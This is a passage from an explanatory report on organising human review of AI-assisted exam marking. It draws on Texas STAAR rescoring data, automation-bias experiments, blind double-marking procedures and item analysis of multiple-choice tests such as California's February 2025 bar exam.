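Doubling the human check to 20 per cent of essays would have left the summary figures looking just as normal, although the assistant superintendent suggested that checking one in ten might not be enough. The larger check would have included about 280 errors among 150,000 essays, which is the same proportion as in the 10 per cent check.

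Reading the essays whose two marks differed most would have helped more. If one in ten of the errors was as bad as the worst one in Lowell, the check included about 14 essays whose marks were six points apart on a seven-point scale. Competent markers almost never differ by that much, so anyone who read those essays would have had a good chance of finding the fault. New Zealand's reviewers found their six damaged essays by looking at extreme differences like these.

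Breaking the results down by day or batch can also help. Suppose the fault lasted one day and affected 1,400 of the 7,500 essays marked that day. The check would include about 750 of that day's essays, and about 140 of those, or 19 per cent, would have the wrong mark.

All of this assumes that the marks were already wrong when the check took place. If the fault arose later, such as when a system copied the marks into the results, the check could have found no errors. An exam board can test in advance whether its check would catch such a fault by planting scripts with marks it knows are wrong. The Lowell teacher didn't need statistics to spot the error, because they could see both the good essay and its zero.

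### Scripts the software is unsure about

Some engines attach a confidence value to each mark. The Texas developers take essays that the engine wasn't trained on, compare its marks with human ones, and fit a second model that predicts from the engine's output whether the two marks will match. In spring 2024, people marked the essays whose confidence values were in the lowest tenth. The flagged essays came to 16.5 per cent of the total because the developers retrained the engine during the marking period and either version could flag an essay. Many low-confidence responses are on the border between two marks, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

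Flagged essays are harder to mark. Human and machine marks for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, differed by two points or more on about 10 per cent of essays in the random sample and 18 per cent of flagged ones, averaged over the eight grades. But only about a fifth of eligible essays were flagged, so flagging probably caught only a little over a third of the large differences (0.2 × 18 ÷ 10 = 0.36). The rest were on essays that the engine had marked with higher confidence. Two human readers also agreed less often on flagged essays, so one extra reader doesn't settle the mark. Texas uses two readers for every essay sent to people, and adds an expert if their marks differ by more than a point.

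Confidence flags can't help if the software marks a script before that stage. In early 2024, San Antonio Report, like ESC Region 13, described people reviewing very short or copied responses. The technical report for that spring, however, describes the software giving about 10 per cent of essays an automatic zero, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or because at least 80 per cent of the text was copied. No person marked these essays. The random sample seems to have left them out too, since it covered 9 per cent of all essays, which is a tenth of the remaining 90 per cent. Most of these zeros are probably right. But if a transfer fault cut a long essay down to one line, it would get an automatic zero and nobody would check it.

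Using confidence values to choose scripts can also create a gap between groups that wasn't in the software's original marks. Suppose the software makes 100 serious errors in each of two groups of 1,000 students, and people correct every error on the scripts it flags. If the flagged scripts contain 60 of the errors in group A but only 30 in group B, group A is left with 40 errors and group B with 70. This could happen if the developers had few scripts from group B when they fitted the confidence model.

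The Texas report breaks down the random sample by student group, but not the low-confidence essays, so it doesn't show whether the low-confidence flag works equally well for every group. The agency could check this with data it already has, because each essay in the random sample has a human mark, an engine mark and a confidence value from the engine. For each group, the agency could count the essays where the two marks differ widely and work out what share of them the flag would have caught.

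### Scripts near a grade boundary

A one-mark error matters most when it changes a student's grade. The handwritten-exam study shows how quickly this risk falls with distance from the boundary. On 20 papers, the AI's totals averaged 0.68 marks higher than the teacher's, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.68. The AI's total would therefore usually be somewhere between 0.7 marks below the teacher's and 2.0 marks above it. The pass mark was 10 out of 20. If the differences follow a normal distribution, these are the chances that the AI's total leads to the wrong result:

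| Teacher's mark | Correct result | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fail | 3% |
| 9 | Fail | 32% |
| 9.5 | Fail | 60% |
| 10 | Pass | 16% |
| 11 | Pass | Under 1% |

Because the AI marked generously, most of the wrong results would be undeserved passes. The teacher is likely to disagree with the AI about whether a paper passes only if the AI's total is between about 9.3 and 12, so those are the papers worth having a person mark. Reviewing every paper within two marks of the pass mark of 10 would waste time on papers with totals of 8 and 9, nearly all of which deserve to fail.

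A school should still leave some margin, because the offset is uncertain. It was 1.18 marks in the separate sample of 15 papers. The course's only teacher gave all the human marks, and corrected some human and automated marks before calculating the results, which probably made the agreement between them look slightly better.

Boundary review can also flag so many papers that it saves very little work. The study's rules flagged any paper within two marks of 10, 14 or 17, the boundaries for a pass, a B and an A. Together these bands cover every total from 8 to 19. The rules flagged 46 of the 60 papers, mostly because their totals fell in these bands. A school with several boundaries on a short exam has to use narrower bands or check only the boundary that matters most.

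In Texas, people automatically re-mark a student's essay if the student's total score is just below a performance level, but not if it is just above one. The Texas Education Agency's notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (2026) says that this began in December 2025 and applies to totals within one point of the next level. State law requires it only from the 2027–28 school year. Schools will not pay for the automatic re-marking under the new law, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

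This rule helps students who narrowly missed a level, but nobody checks whether others narrowly reached one by mistake. Suppose 1,000 students are one point short and another 1,000 have just enough, and a second marker would raise a fifth of the essays in each group and lower another fifth. Re-marking only the first group lifts up to 200 students to the higher level, while the 200 in the second group who would have dropped stay there. More students therefore reach the level even if the original marks were right on average. A state may reasonably prefer this, since a wrong fail can do more harm than a wrong pass. But if the AI is as generous as the one in the handwritten-exam study, the state would be re-marking the group with fewer mistakes.

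The rule can also miss the students whom the software treats worst. If the software takes two marks off a group's work, a student who deserves 10.5 gets 8.5. That is outside a one-mark band around the pass mark, so nobody re-marks the paper. A school that knows of a bias like this should widen the band for everyone, so that it treats identical work the same way.

### Why successful appeals do not give an error rate

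In 2025 the Dallas school district asked Texas to re-mark 5,420 tests, and 35 per cent came back with higher scores. That figure depends on which tests the district chose, so it can't be treated as the software's error rate across all tests. An agency official told another district that schools usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of a change.

By the end of July 2025, schools across the state had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed. The share of all tests that deserved a higher score would be 0.2 per cent if none of the other tests did, and about 28 per cent if the submitted tests were typical.

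Appeals can also succeed when the first marker made no mistake. The Dallas Morning News reports that the agency never lowers a score after an appeal. In the random sample from spring 2024, two human readers gave different marks for ideas to between 31 and 40 per cent of essays, depending on the grade. If the second reader gives the higher mark in about half of these cases, re-marking human-marked essays under the same rule would raise roughly 16 to 20 per cent of marks. Some of the increases in Dallas probably result from disagreements of this kind.

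In July 2025, a Texas appeal court ruled against districts that had challenged the computer scoring. The judge wrote that rescoring can show whether the software's score matched a person's, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is true of a single essay, but if several people marked a random sample blind, their marks could show whether the first marks were too low.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests, and 85 per cent came back with higher scores, nearly 40 per cent of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that schools submitted. Careful selection could produce a high success rate, but it is less able to explain such large increases. Automatic zeros given in error could explain them. In spring 2024, the software gave automatic zeros to almost 16 per cent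 of third-grade essays, more than in any other grade. No published figures show whether wrong zeros caused the 2025 increases, but re-marking a random sample of third-grade essays, including the zeros, would show this.

Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026) covers the next round. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports 64,489 requests in spring 2026, of which more than 13,300 led to higher scores. The success rate therefore fell to about 21 per cent. This doesn't show that the software improved, because schools that submit three times as many tests probably include weaker cases.

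People had given the original mark in 42 per cent of the successful appeals, although they mark only about a quarter of responses. This isn't evidence that people mark worse than the software either. Their share includes the essays the engine was unsure about, on which even two people often disagree, and the figures don't show how many of the requests concerned human marks. (A separate correction of short typed answers in 2026, reported by The Texas Tribune, didn't involve the essay engine at all.)

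### Who can afford to contest a mark

A rescoring request costs $50 if the score stays the same. The fee is older than computer scoring, and a school official quoted by San Antonio Report thought it was meant to stop districts from sending everything back. At that price, Dallas's unsuccessful requests in 2025 would have cost about $176,000, or $93 for each score that went up. According to Government Technology, even Dallas limited its requests because of the fee.

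A large district can spread this cost over thousands of tests, but a family with one test risks losing $50. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would take the risk. The district paid for 59 of the school's students instead. Scores rose for 22 of them, and seven who had failed the English test now passed, which spared some of them a remedial class. Students who wrote the same essays in a district that didn't submit them would still have failing scores.

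Districts also have their own reasons to contest marks, because the scores affect the state's ratings of their schools. The Austin Chronicle reported that after Arlington's school district sent tests back, 38 of its schools received higher scores, and some moved up a whole letter grade. A district that wants better ratings will choose the tests most likely to improve them, which may not be those of the students the software treated worst.

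Removing the fee would help, but students would still have to suspect a mistake. In the handwritten-exam study, every student received a scan of the paper and the AI's report, had at least five working days to read them, and could have the teacher re-mark any question without having to give a reason. This system is much fairer than one with a $50 fee, but it still favours students who understand the marking criteria and feel able to challenge a teacher, so a school shouldn't rely on it to find bias.

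### How to divide the available hours

For example, a department with 1,000 scripts and time to mark 250 could draw 100 at random, mark 90 near the pass mark and 30 that the software is unsure about, and keep time for 30 that students contest. It should draw the random sample first, from all 1,000 scripts, including blank ones and automatic zeros. These numbers are only a starting point. If the random sample shows that the software is often wrong when it is confident, the department should mark fewer of the scripts the software is unsure about and more of those it is confident about.

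The department also has to keep the results of each method separate. Suppose 10 of the 100 random scripts have a serious error, as do 45 of the 150 it chose for other reasons. Combining the two groups gives an error rate of 22 per cent (55 of 250), but the best estimate for the whole set of scripts is the random scripts' 10 per cent.

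## How to organise review so that it is not a formality

Choosing the right scripts achieves little if the reviewer approves the marks without reading them. In Catalonia, prison officials receive an automated estimate of each inmate's risk of reoffending and can confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the estimate only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend. The officials may be right to confirm most of the other ratings, so the low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that they are careless. But they can finish a case without forming their own opinion, and so can a teacher whose screen shows a suggested mark and an "approve" button.

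### What the marker sees, and in what order

Hiding students' names takes very little effort, and markers can't react to a name they don't see. It works less well if the essay contains clues about the writer, or if teachers recognise their own students' work. Two teachers can make such recognition less likely by swapping classes. Hiding names also stops markers from quietly adding marks for a student who was ill. A department that wants to make such allowances can do so after the marking, under a rule that applies to everyone.

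Reviewers can also give their own mark before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, and showed them an estimate of guilt from a supposed AI system. One group saw the estimate first and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first. The estimate fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Wrong estimates made people's judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw the estimate first.

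Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice followed it less than those who saw the advice first, though neither group ignored it completely. Neither experiment involved marking essays, but anchoring on a number should work in much the same way when people mark.

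The main argument for showing markers the software's mark is that it can help when the software is accurate. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, had people mark English essays by Chinese school students with and without an AI system's scores and explanations. The expert markers' QWK, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, rose from 0.71 to 0.77 with the system's help. But markers can get this help after recording their own mark. The department then has both marks and can see what the suggestion changed, which it can't do if the marker sees the suggestion first.

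Written feedback can follow the same order. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a university course in which teaching assistants received AI-drafted feedback only after they had finished grading. The draft could therefore save them writing time without influencing the mark.

### A rubric with specific criteria

The best-known evidence that rubrics reduce prejudice comes from an experiment by David Quinn, who describes it in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He showed 1,549 American teachers a short handwritten story by a second-grade boy about his weekend. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one.

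The teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no explanation of what the levels meant. About 35 per cent of those who read the "Connor" version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30 per cent for "Dashawn", a gap of 4.7 percentage points. They then rated the same story using a four-point rubric for how well the writer recounted an event. In both groups, about 37 per cent gave one of the top two ratings.

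The gap on the vague scale was about 8 points among white teachers, and teachers of colour showed no evidence of bias. Quinn's tests of racial attitudes did not predict which teachers were biased, so a school could not have used them to choose fairer markers.

The experiment is weaker evidence for rubrics than it appears. If half the teachers read each version, the margin of error on the 4.7-point gap is also about 4.7 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. The teachers always used the rubric second, when they had already thought about the story. The rubric also had fewer points than the vague scale and covered something narrower. Quinn acknowledges the difference in length and adds that the teachers had no training with the rubric and were not marking their own students. Still, a clear rubric takes little effort to write, and markers need one anyway to explain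 their marks.

Markers should record a mark for each criterion as well as a total, because matching totals can hide a disagreement about the rules. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, watched mathematics teachers mark in a workshop. Two teachers each took one mark off a student's answer, one because the units were missing and the other because the units were missing and the answer was in the wrong form. When another student gave the right units in the wrong form, the first teacher awarded full marks, which a senior teacher ruled incorrect.

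The marks that software gives for different criteria can be less independent than they look. Sunkavalli found that when a language model scores several criteria in one response, the scores all reflect a general impression of the essay. Requesting each score separately halved this effect in an exploratory test.

### The work of accepting and the work of changing

Many review screens let a marker accept a mark with one click but ask for a new mark and a reason if the marker disagrees. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online, using data extraction rather than marking. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that had supposedly come from an AI system, and said whether the figure was correct. Half of them also had to enter the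 right figure whenever they answered "incorrect".

The people with this extra work made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others. That difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The additional missed errors matter in a review of marks, because its purpose is to find wrong marks.

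How often people noticed an error also depended on its type. They caught 82 per cent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31 per cent of errors that they could only recognise by understanding a rule. Essay reviewers can probably also spot a mistyped mark much more easily than a misapplied criterion. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but the bonus was only £0.75.

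Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did among the 1,230 participants whom Beck and colleagues had surveyed a week earlier. Those with favourable views of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. A department with several markers could reasonably avoid giving the whole review to those most enthusiastic about AI.

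In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) required assessors to explain any disagreement with the AI. Uma and colleagues suggest asking for a brief reason when a teacher overturns a mark, and perhaps showing an "are you sure?" prompt if the software was confident. The reasons help find faults in the software, but these designs make it easier to agree than to disagree. I would ask for the same short note whether the teacher accepts or changes the mark, such as which passage justifies the mark for argument. Beck and colleagues did not test this, but they propose having one person judge whether the suggestion is right and a different person correct it.

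### Explanations and confidence labels

Uma and colleagues built a system that marks short mathematics answers from Singapore primary schools and labels each mark as high or low confidence. They tested it with 14 experienced teachers, who each worked through 32 answers under time pressure. Teachers could mark each answer alone or open the AI's mark and then accept or change it. The explanation of the AI's mark was either a step-by-step account of the rules and criteria applied or a short summary.

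The results separate the teachers' willingness to rely on the AI from their ability to tell when it was wrong:

| Explanation and confidence label | AI mark accepted | Wrong AI marks changed | Right AI marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, high | 84% | 57% | 95% |
| Step by step, low | 48% | 62% | 86% |
| Summary, high | 73% | 64% | 87% |
| Summary, low | 38% | 69% | 64% |

The last two columns include only answers for which the teacher opened the AI's mark. With step-by-step explanations, teachers accepted more marks and caught somewhat fewer of the wrong ones. Even in the best condition, they left about three in ten wrong marks unchanged. One teacher reasoned that the mark was probably correct because the AI was using the right rubric.

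The step-by-step version could still be the better choice, because teachers who saw only a summary caught slightly more errors but made many more correct marks wrong. Suppose 100 high-confidence marks include 10 wrong ones, and a teacher opens them all. At the rates in the table, about 9 marks would be wrong after a review with step-by-step explanations, and about 15 with summaries.

I wouldn't choose a product based on these numbers. The 14 teachers made at most 448 decisions across the four conditions, so a difference of seven percentage points in the share of wrong marks caught may amount to only a few decisions. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, the company that funded the study and supplied the data, and the teachers were its employees. Mathematics answers are also easier to check against a rule than essays.

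Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help people notice errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to adopt a language model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test, people overcame 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors when they saw its explanations and 27.5 per cent when they saw only its answers. Perhaps people can check each step of a logical argument against the question, whereas an explanation of a fact often contains nothing they can check.

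If that is right, the most useful explanation of an essay mark is one the marker can check against the essay, such as the sentence the software treated as the main claim. A fluent paragraph about "good but underdeveloped analysis" is less useful because it could fit hundreds of essays. Goulas and colleagues have registered a trial of short explanations, which should provide more direct evidence about marking.

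### What training can do

Telling people about AI's weaknesses may just make them distrust it indiscriminately. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong. Some students had first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The others had read only a general introduction.

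Students who read the longer text adopted 49 per cent of the wrong solutions, compared with 56 per cent in the other group. That difference is not statistically significant, and with so few students the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the study doesn't show that training is useless. But the students who read the longer text also rejected significantly more of the correct solutions, 37 per cent compared with 19 per cent.

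Urging people to be sceptical has similar problems. Peters and Scharlau found, in image-classification experiments summarised by the German research centre TRR 318, that calls for distrust did not improve people's performance with faulty AI advice and tended to worsen it. People who are already sceptical may check more carefully, as in the emissions experiment, but telling everyone to be sceptical doesn't necessarily have the same effect.

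Longer, practical training looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop in which French students aged 13 to 15 practised judging and improving a chatbot's answers. Two days later, on science problems the workshop had not covered, they judged the chatbot's answers more accurately than students who hadn't attended. After a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent in the other group. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 students who had attended the workshop missed the test.

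None of these studies trained teachers to review marks. The safest inference is that markers should practise reviewing machine marks, some right and some wrong, and then find out which ones they misjudged. They also need practice with the rubric, because Quinn cites earlier research suggesting that rubrics don't make grading more reliable unless teachers have learned to use them.

### Time and responsibility

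A 1,000-word essay takes about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer who approves 30 such essays an hour cannot have read them all, and one who approves 15 has had no time to think about them. A department can work out the minimum reading time for its own essays and plan reviewers' hours accordingly.

The benefit of time beyond this minimum is less clear. In the emissions experiment, slower participants were more accurate after adjustment for other differences, but they also changed more correct figures. The Estonian students who took longer over solutions adopted fewer of them, whether the solutions were wrong or correct. A time log is therefore useful for finding impossibly fast reviews, but not for ranking markers.

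Large time savings are a reason to check what markers have stopped doing. In a workshop, Ersozlu and colleagues asked six assessors to mark portfolios by trainee teachers, which normally take three to four hours each. The assessors averaged 79 minutes per portfolio without AI and about 13 with it. They said they saved time on writing, not on examining evidence. But they marked a different portfolio each time, always in the same order, and the researchers did not compare the marks with a trusted reference.

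Somebody also has to answer for each mark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But accountability can push markers towards the software's marks if they have to defend every override and can blame the software for every mark they accept. The department should tell markers that they are equally responsible for the marks they accept and the marks they change.

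Overruling the software shouldn't need a manager's permission or count against a marker, even if a colleague later disagrees. The department shouldn't set a target for how many marks to change, because a low target discourages corrections and a high one encourages needless changes. Putting these rules in writing would give markers the kind of guidance that the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment asked for.

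### A procedure for 300 essays and two markers

Suppose a department has 300 essays of about 1,000 words, marked out of 100, and a marker needs eight minutes for each. The times and disagreement rates in this example are assumptions, which a department should replace with its own figures.

An administrator first replaces names with numbers, and the software marks all the essays without showing anyone the results. Both markers then independently mark the same 40 randomly chosen essays and discuss their differences. This gives them practice with the rubric and shows how severely the software marks compared with them. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays are enough to achieve most of the error reduction possible from such calibration.

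Calibration matters because comparing raw AI and human marks can be useless. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI marks for physics essays averaged 52.4 and human marks 66.3, so a limit of eight marks would have flagged most of the essays. When the AI was also given five marked examples, its average rose to 64.0. But the human markers agreed very little with each other, and the paper warns that a model can match the overall distribution of marks without telling good essays from bad. The department should therefore check whether the software ranks the 40 essays in roughly the same order as the two markers' averages do. If it doesn't, using its marks to choose essays for second marking would be little better than choosing them at random.

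The markers then divide the other 260 essays between them and mark them blind. If a marker's result differs from the calibrated machine mark by more than eight, the other marker also marks the essay, without seeing either result. If the two human marks are within eight of each other, their average stands. Otherwise the markers meet and look at the essay, both sets of notes and, for the first time, the machine's mark and the passages it cites. These can help. In about 7 per cent of the judgements compared in the portfolio study, the AI pointed to evidence that the assessors had not mentioned. If the markers still can't agree, the head of department decides.

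If the differences between human and machine marks have a standard deviation of six, 18 per cent of the 260 essays, or 47, go to the second marker. Suppose a third of those need a meeting:

| Step | Calculation | Hours of staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names, run the software, compare marks | Fixed | 2.0 |
| Both markers mark 40 essays | 40 × 2 × 8 minutes | 10.7 |
| Discuss the 40 essays | 2 people × 2 hours | 4.0 |
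| First blind mark for the rest | 260 × 8 minutes | 34.7 |
| Second blind mark | 47 × 8 minutes | 6.3 |
| Meetings about remaining disagreements | 16 × 2 people × 10 minutes | 5.3 |
| Total | | 63.0 |

A limit of six marks would send 82 essays to the second marker, and a limit of ten would send 25. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, suggest setting the limit at the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which here would be about 12 marks in either direction. That method flags about 5 per cent of essays however good or bad the marking is, so I would base the limit on the size of error that matters to a student.

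Excellent and very weak essays will probably go to the second marker more often than others. The University of Cambridge describes a report in which every AI system, on average, marked essays several points below the human mark when that mark was 75, and several points above it when it was 50. Subtracting the same number from every machine mark can't correct this.

### Compared with approving the machine's marks

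If the two markers simply approved the machine's marks at two minutes an essay, they would need 10 hours instead of 63, but they would have only half the time it takes to read each essay. Without software, marking every essay once would take 40 hours, and marking every essay twice would take 80 before any meetings. The blind procedure therefore saves no work compared with marking each essay once. It uses the software to decide which essays most need a second marker.

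A department with only 10 hours could mark 75 essays blind, choosing them by the methods in the previous section. It would have to tell students that nobody had read the others.

The arrangements also differ in how much of the software's bias reaches the final marks. Suppose the software under-marks one group by three marks relative to everyone else, and the human markers are fair. Approving marks unread leaves the whole gap. If the reviewers removed about half of it, as the Greek teachers did with a much more obvious error, 1.5 marks would remain. In the blind procedure the machine's mark doesn't count towards the result, so nearly all of the gap disappears.

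A little of the machine's bias can return through the choice of essays for second marking. Because the machine marks one group low, its largest disagreements with the first marker on that group's essays tend to occur where the first marker was generous. The second mark then usually lowers the result, while many essays that the first marker treated harshly never get a second mark. About 24 per cent of the group's essays would get a second mark, compared with 18 per cent of the others'. If human and machine errors are about equally large and the department averages the two human marks, the group loses about 0.3 of a mark.

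Like any second marking, the blind procedure cannot remove a prejudice that both markers share.

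## What multiple-choice scoring needs instead of re-marking

Re-marking multiple-choice answer sheets by hand does not reduce prejudice. With a fixed answer key, the same choice gets the same mark whoever made it, so a student's name or writing style cannot affect the marking. At best, a teacher who re-marks the sheets will catch an answer that the scanner misread.

The test can still be wrong or unfair, because people decide what each question says, which answer earns the mark, what a wrong answer costs and how many marks make a pass. A mistake in one of these decisions can affect everyone who took the test, and may cost some students more than others:

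| Step | What can go wrong | Who loses most | Human check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | Two defensible answers, or a setting that only some students know | Students who don't know the setting | Expert review before the test, comparison of equally able groups after it |
| Setting the key | The key lists a wrong answer | Students who know the right one | A colleague answers the questions without the key, then item analysis |
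| Reading the response | Software misreads a letter, or the list lacks a valid typed answer | Students with unusual handwriting or spelling | Reading doubtful cases and a random sample |
| Applying the scoring rule | A penalty discourages reasonable guesses | Students who leave questions blank | Counting blanks in each group |
| Scaling and setting pass marks | A faulty conversion from marks to grades | Depends on the fault | Comparing results with other evidence about the same students |

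### Writing the questions

California's bar exam of February 2025 is the best-documented recent case of trouble at this step. The State Bar wanted to save money by letting candidates sit the exam at home. Its usual supplier didn't allow that, so the State Bar needed 200 new multiple-choice questions. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), it left six months for writing and checking them, whereas the usual supplier may take up to three years. Most came from Kaplan, a test-preparation company, and some from the State Bar's own exam for first-year law students. When staff noticed that some topics were missing, they asked ACS Ventures, a testing consultancy, to fill the gaps, and it drafted 29 of the questions with ChatGPT.

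After the exam, ACS Ventures looked for questions that were too easy or too hard, had options that hardly anyone chose, or failed to separate strong candidates from weak ones. California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026) compares the three sources:

| Source | Questions | With performance issues | Removed from scoring |
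|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Ventures, drafted with ChatGPT | 29 | 45% | 21% |
| Kaplan | 117 | 16% | 15% |
| First-year law exam | 54 | 15% | 11% |

The difference in performance issues is too large to be chance, but the difference in removals could easily be. The comparison also involves more than AI versus human writers. ACS Ventures wrote its questions late, for topics nobody else had covered, and almost half were on criminal law and procedure. It edited the drafts for structure but not for legal accuracy. It also facilitated the panels that reviewed the questions and analysed the results, and the State Bar acknowledged that giving one company all these roles increased the risk of perceived conflicts of interest.

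Studies of medical exams have found mixed results on whether AI-written multiple-choice questions are worse than human-written ones. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 56 per cent of the AI-written questions separated strong from weak students poorly, compared with 26 per cent of the human-written ones. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* reports factual errors in 6 per cent of AI-written questions and 4 per cent of human-written ones. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, the two sets of about 15 questions performed almost equally, and the only question the researchers had to exclude was written by teaching staff. Expert review probably matters more than who wrote the first draft. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice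 questions in clinical pathology*, experts discarded 25 per cent of 260 AI-written questions and had to edit another 33 per cent.

California had expert review too, but it was rushed. Panels of lawyers and law teachers read the questions without knowing their source, and raised concerns about 17 of the 29 that the State Bar later left unscored. One expert was then supposed to check all 200 questions for legal accuracy across seven fields of law. Twelve days before the exam, he found six that might be legally wrong, but the State Bar had already printed the papers and loaded the questions onto the exam platform.

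The panels did somewhat better than 17 out of 29 suggests, because not every unscored question was faulty. The State Bar had always planned to score only 175 of the 200 questions, and it dropped at least one that worked well, mainly because 90 per cent of candidates got it right.

### Finding a wrong answer key

Item analysis examines how students as a whole answered each question. Take question 7 from the earlier example, where the key lists C. A school ranks its 300 students by their score on all the other questions, then counts what the strongest and weakest hundred chose:

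| Option | Strongest 100 | Weakest 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| B | 78 | 35 | +43 |
| C (in the key) | 12 | 25 | −13 |
| D | 5 | 20 | −15 |

A question's discrimination is the share of strong students who earn the mark minus the share of weak students who do. Here it is 0.12 − 0.25, or −0.13. A negative value means weaker students did better on the question than stronger ones, which should rarely happen. If B were the right answer, the discrimination would be a healthy 0.43, so the answer key is most likely wrong.

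A person still has to solve the question. If B is right, the school corrects the key and rescores everyone. If B and C are both defensible, it can credit both. If C is right but strong students noticed a complication the author missed, the wording needs fixing before anyone uses the question again.

The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* gives these statistics for dozens of real questions. On one about property law, 68 per cent of candidates chose option A, while the key gave credit for B, which 8 per cent chose, and the question's discrimination was −0.12. Either a wrong key or a hard question with a very tempting wrong option would produce this pattern. Item analysis can also expose technical faults. On a question about constitutional law, only about 4 per cent of candidates had any answer on record, apparently because the exam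 platform had failed to deliver the question.

The State Bar removed 17 questions because their item discrimination was negative, meaning that candidates with higher overall scores tended to do worse on them. Four others had positive values, between 0.05 and 0.20, and it removed them only because its expert doubted their legal accuracy. Item analysis can't replace a subject expert, because a question with an outdated key will look sound in the statistics if most well-prepared candidates have learned the same outdated rule.

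It also needs many students. More than 4,200 people sat the California exam, so a discrimination of −0.13 there is not due to chance, although values of −0.01 or −0.02 are indistinguishable from zero. Testing bodies often calculate discrimination as the correlation between the mark on a question and the total score. In a class of 30, a sound question with a true correlation of 0.20 would come out negative about one time in seven.

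A small school can check the key before the test instead. A colleague answers every question without seeing the key, and the two teachers discuss each difference. Language models can provide more answers to compare with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had several models answer 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, then re-examined every question where at most one model's answer matched the key. This revealed two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and none in the other two exams. Other re-examined questions were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question, so the models' disagreement with a key is a reason to recheck it but doesn't prove it wrong.

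When the answer key is wrong, students who know the right answer lose marks. A group therefore loses more marks if more of its members know the answer, for instance because their school taught the topic and another didn't.

### Questions that are harder for one group

A question can have a correct answer key and still be unfair. Suppose a mathematics problem describes the scoring of a cricket match. Students who don't know cricket must work out what an over is before they can start calculating, so the problem is harder for them than for equally good mathematicians who know the game. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that, among students of equal overall ability, a question is harder for one group than for another.

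Comparing the groups' overall success rates can't reveal this, because one group may have had better teaching and do better on every question. The Mantel-Haenszel method, named after two statisticians, first sorts students by their total score and then compares the groups only within each score level. Suppose these are the results for the cricket question:

| Total score | Group A correct | Group B correct | Odds ratio |
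|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 2.13 |
| Middle | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 2.15 |
| High | 93 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 2.16 |

In the middle row, 80 students in group A answered correctly and 20 answered incorrectly, so the odds of a correct answer are 80 ÷ 20 = 4. For group B, the odds are 65 ÷ 35 = 1.86. The odds ratio is 4 ÷ 1.86, or about 2.15. It would be 1 if the question were equally hard for both groups.

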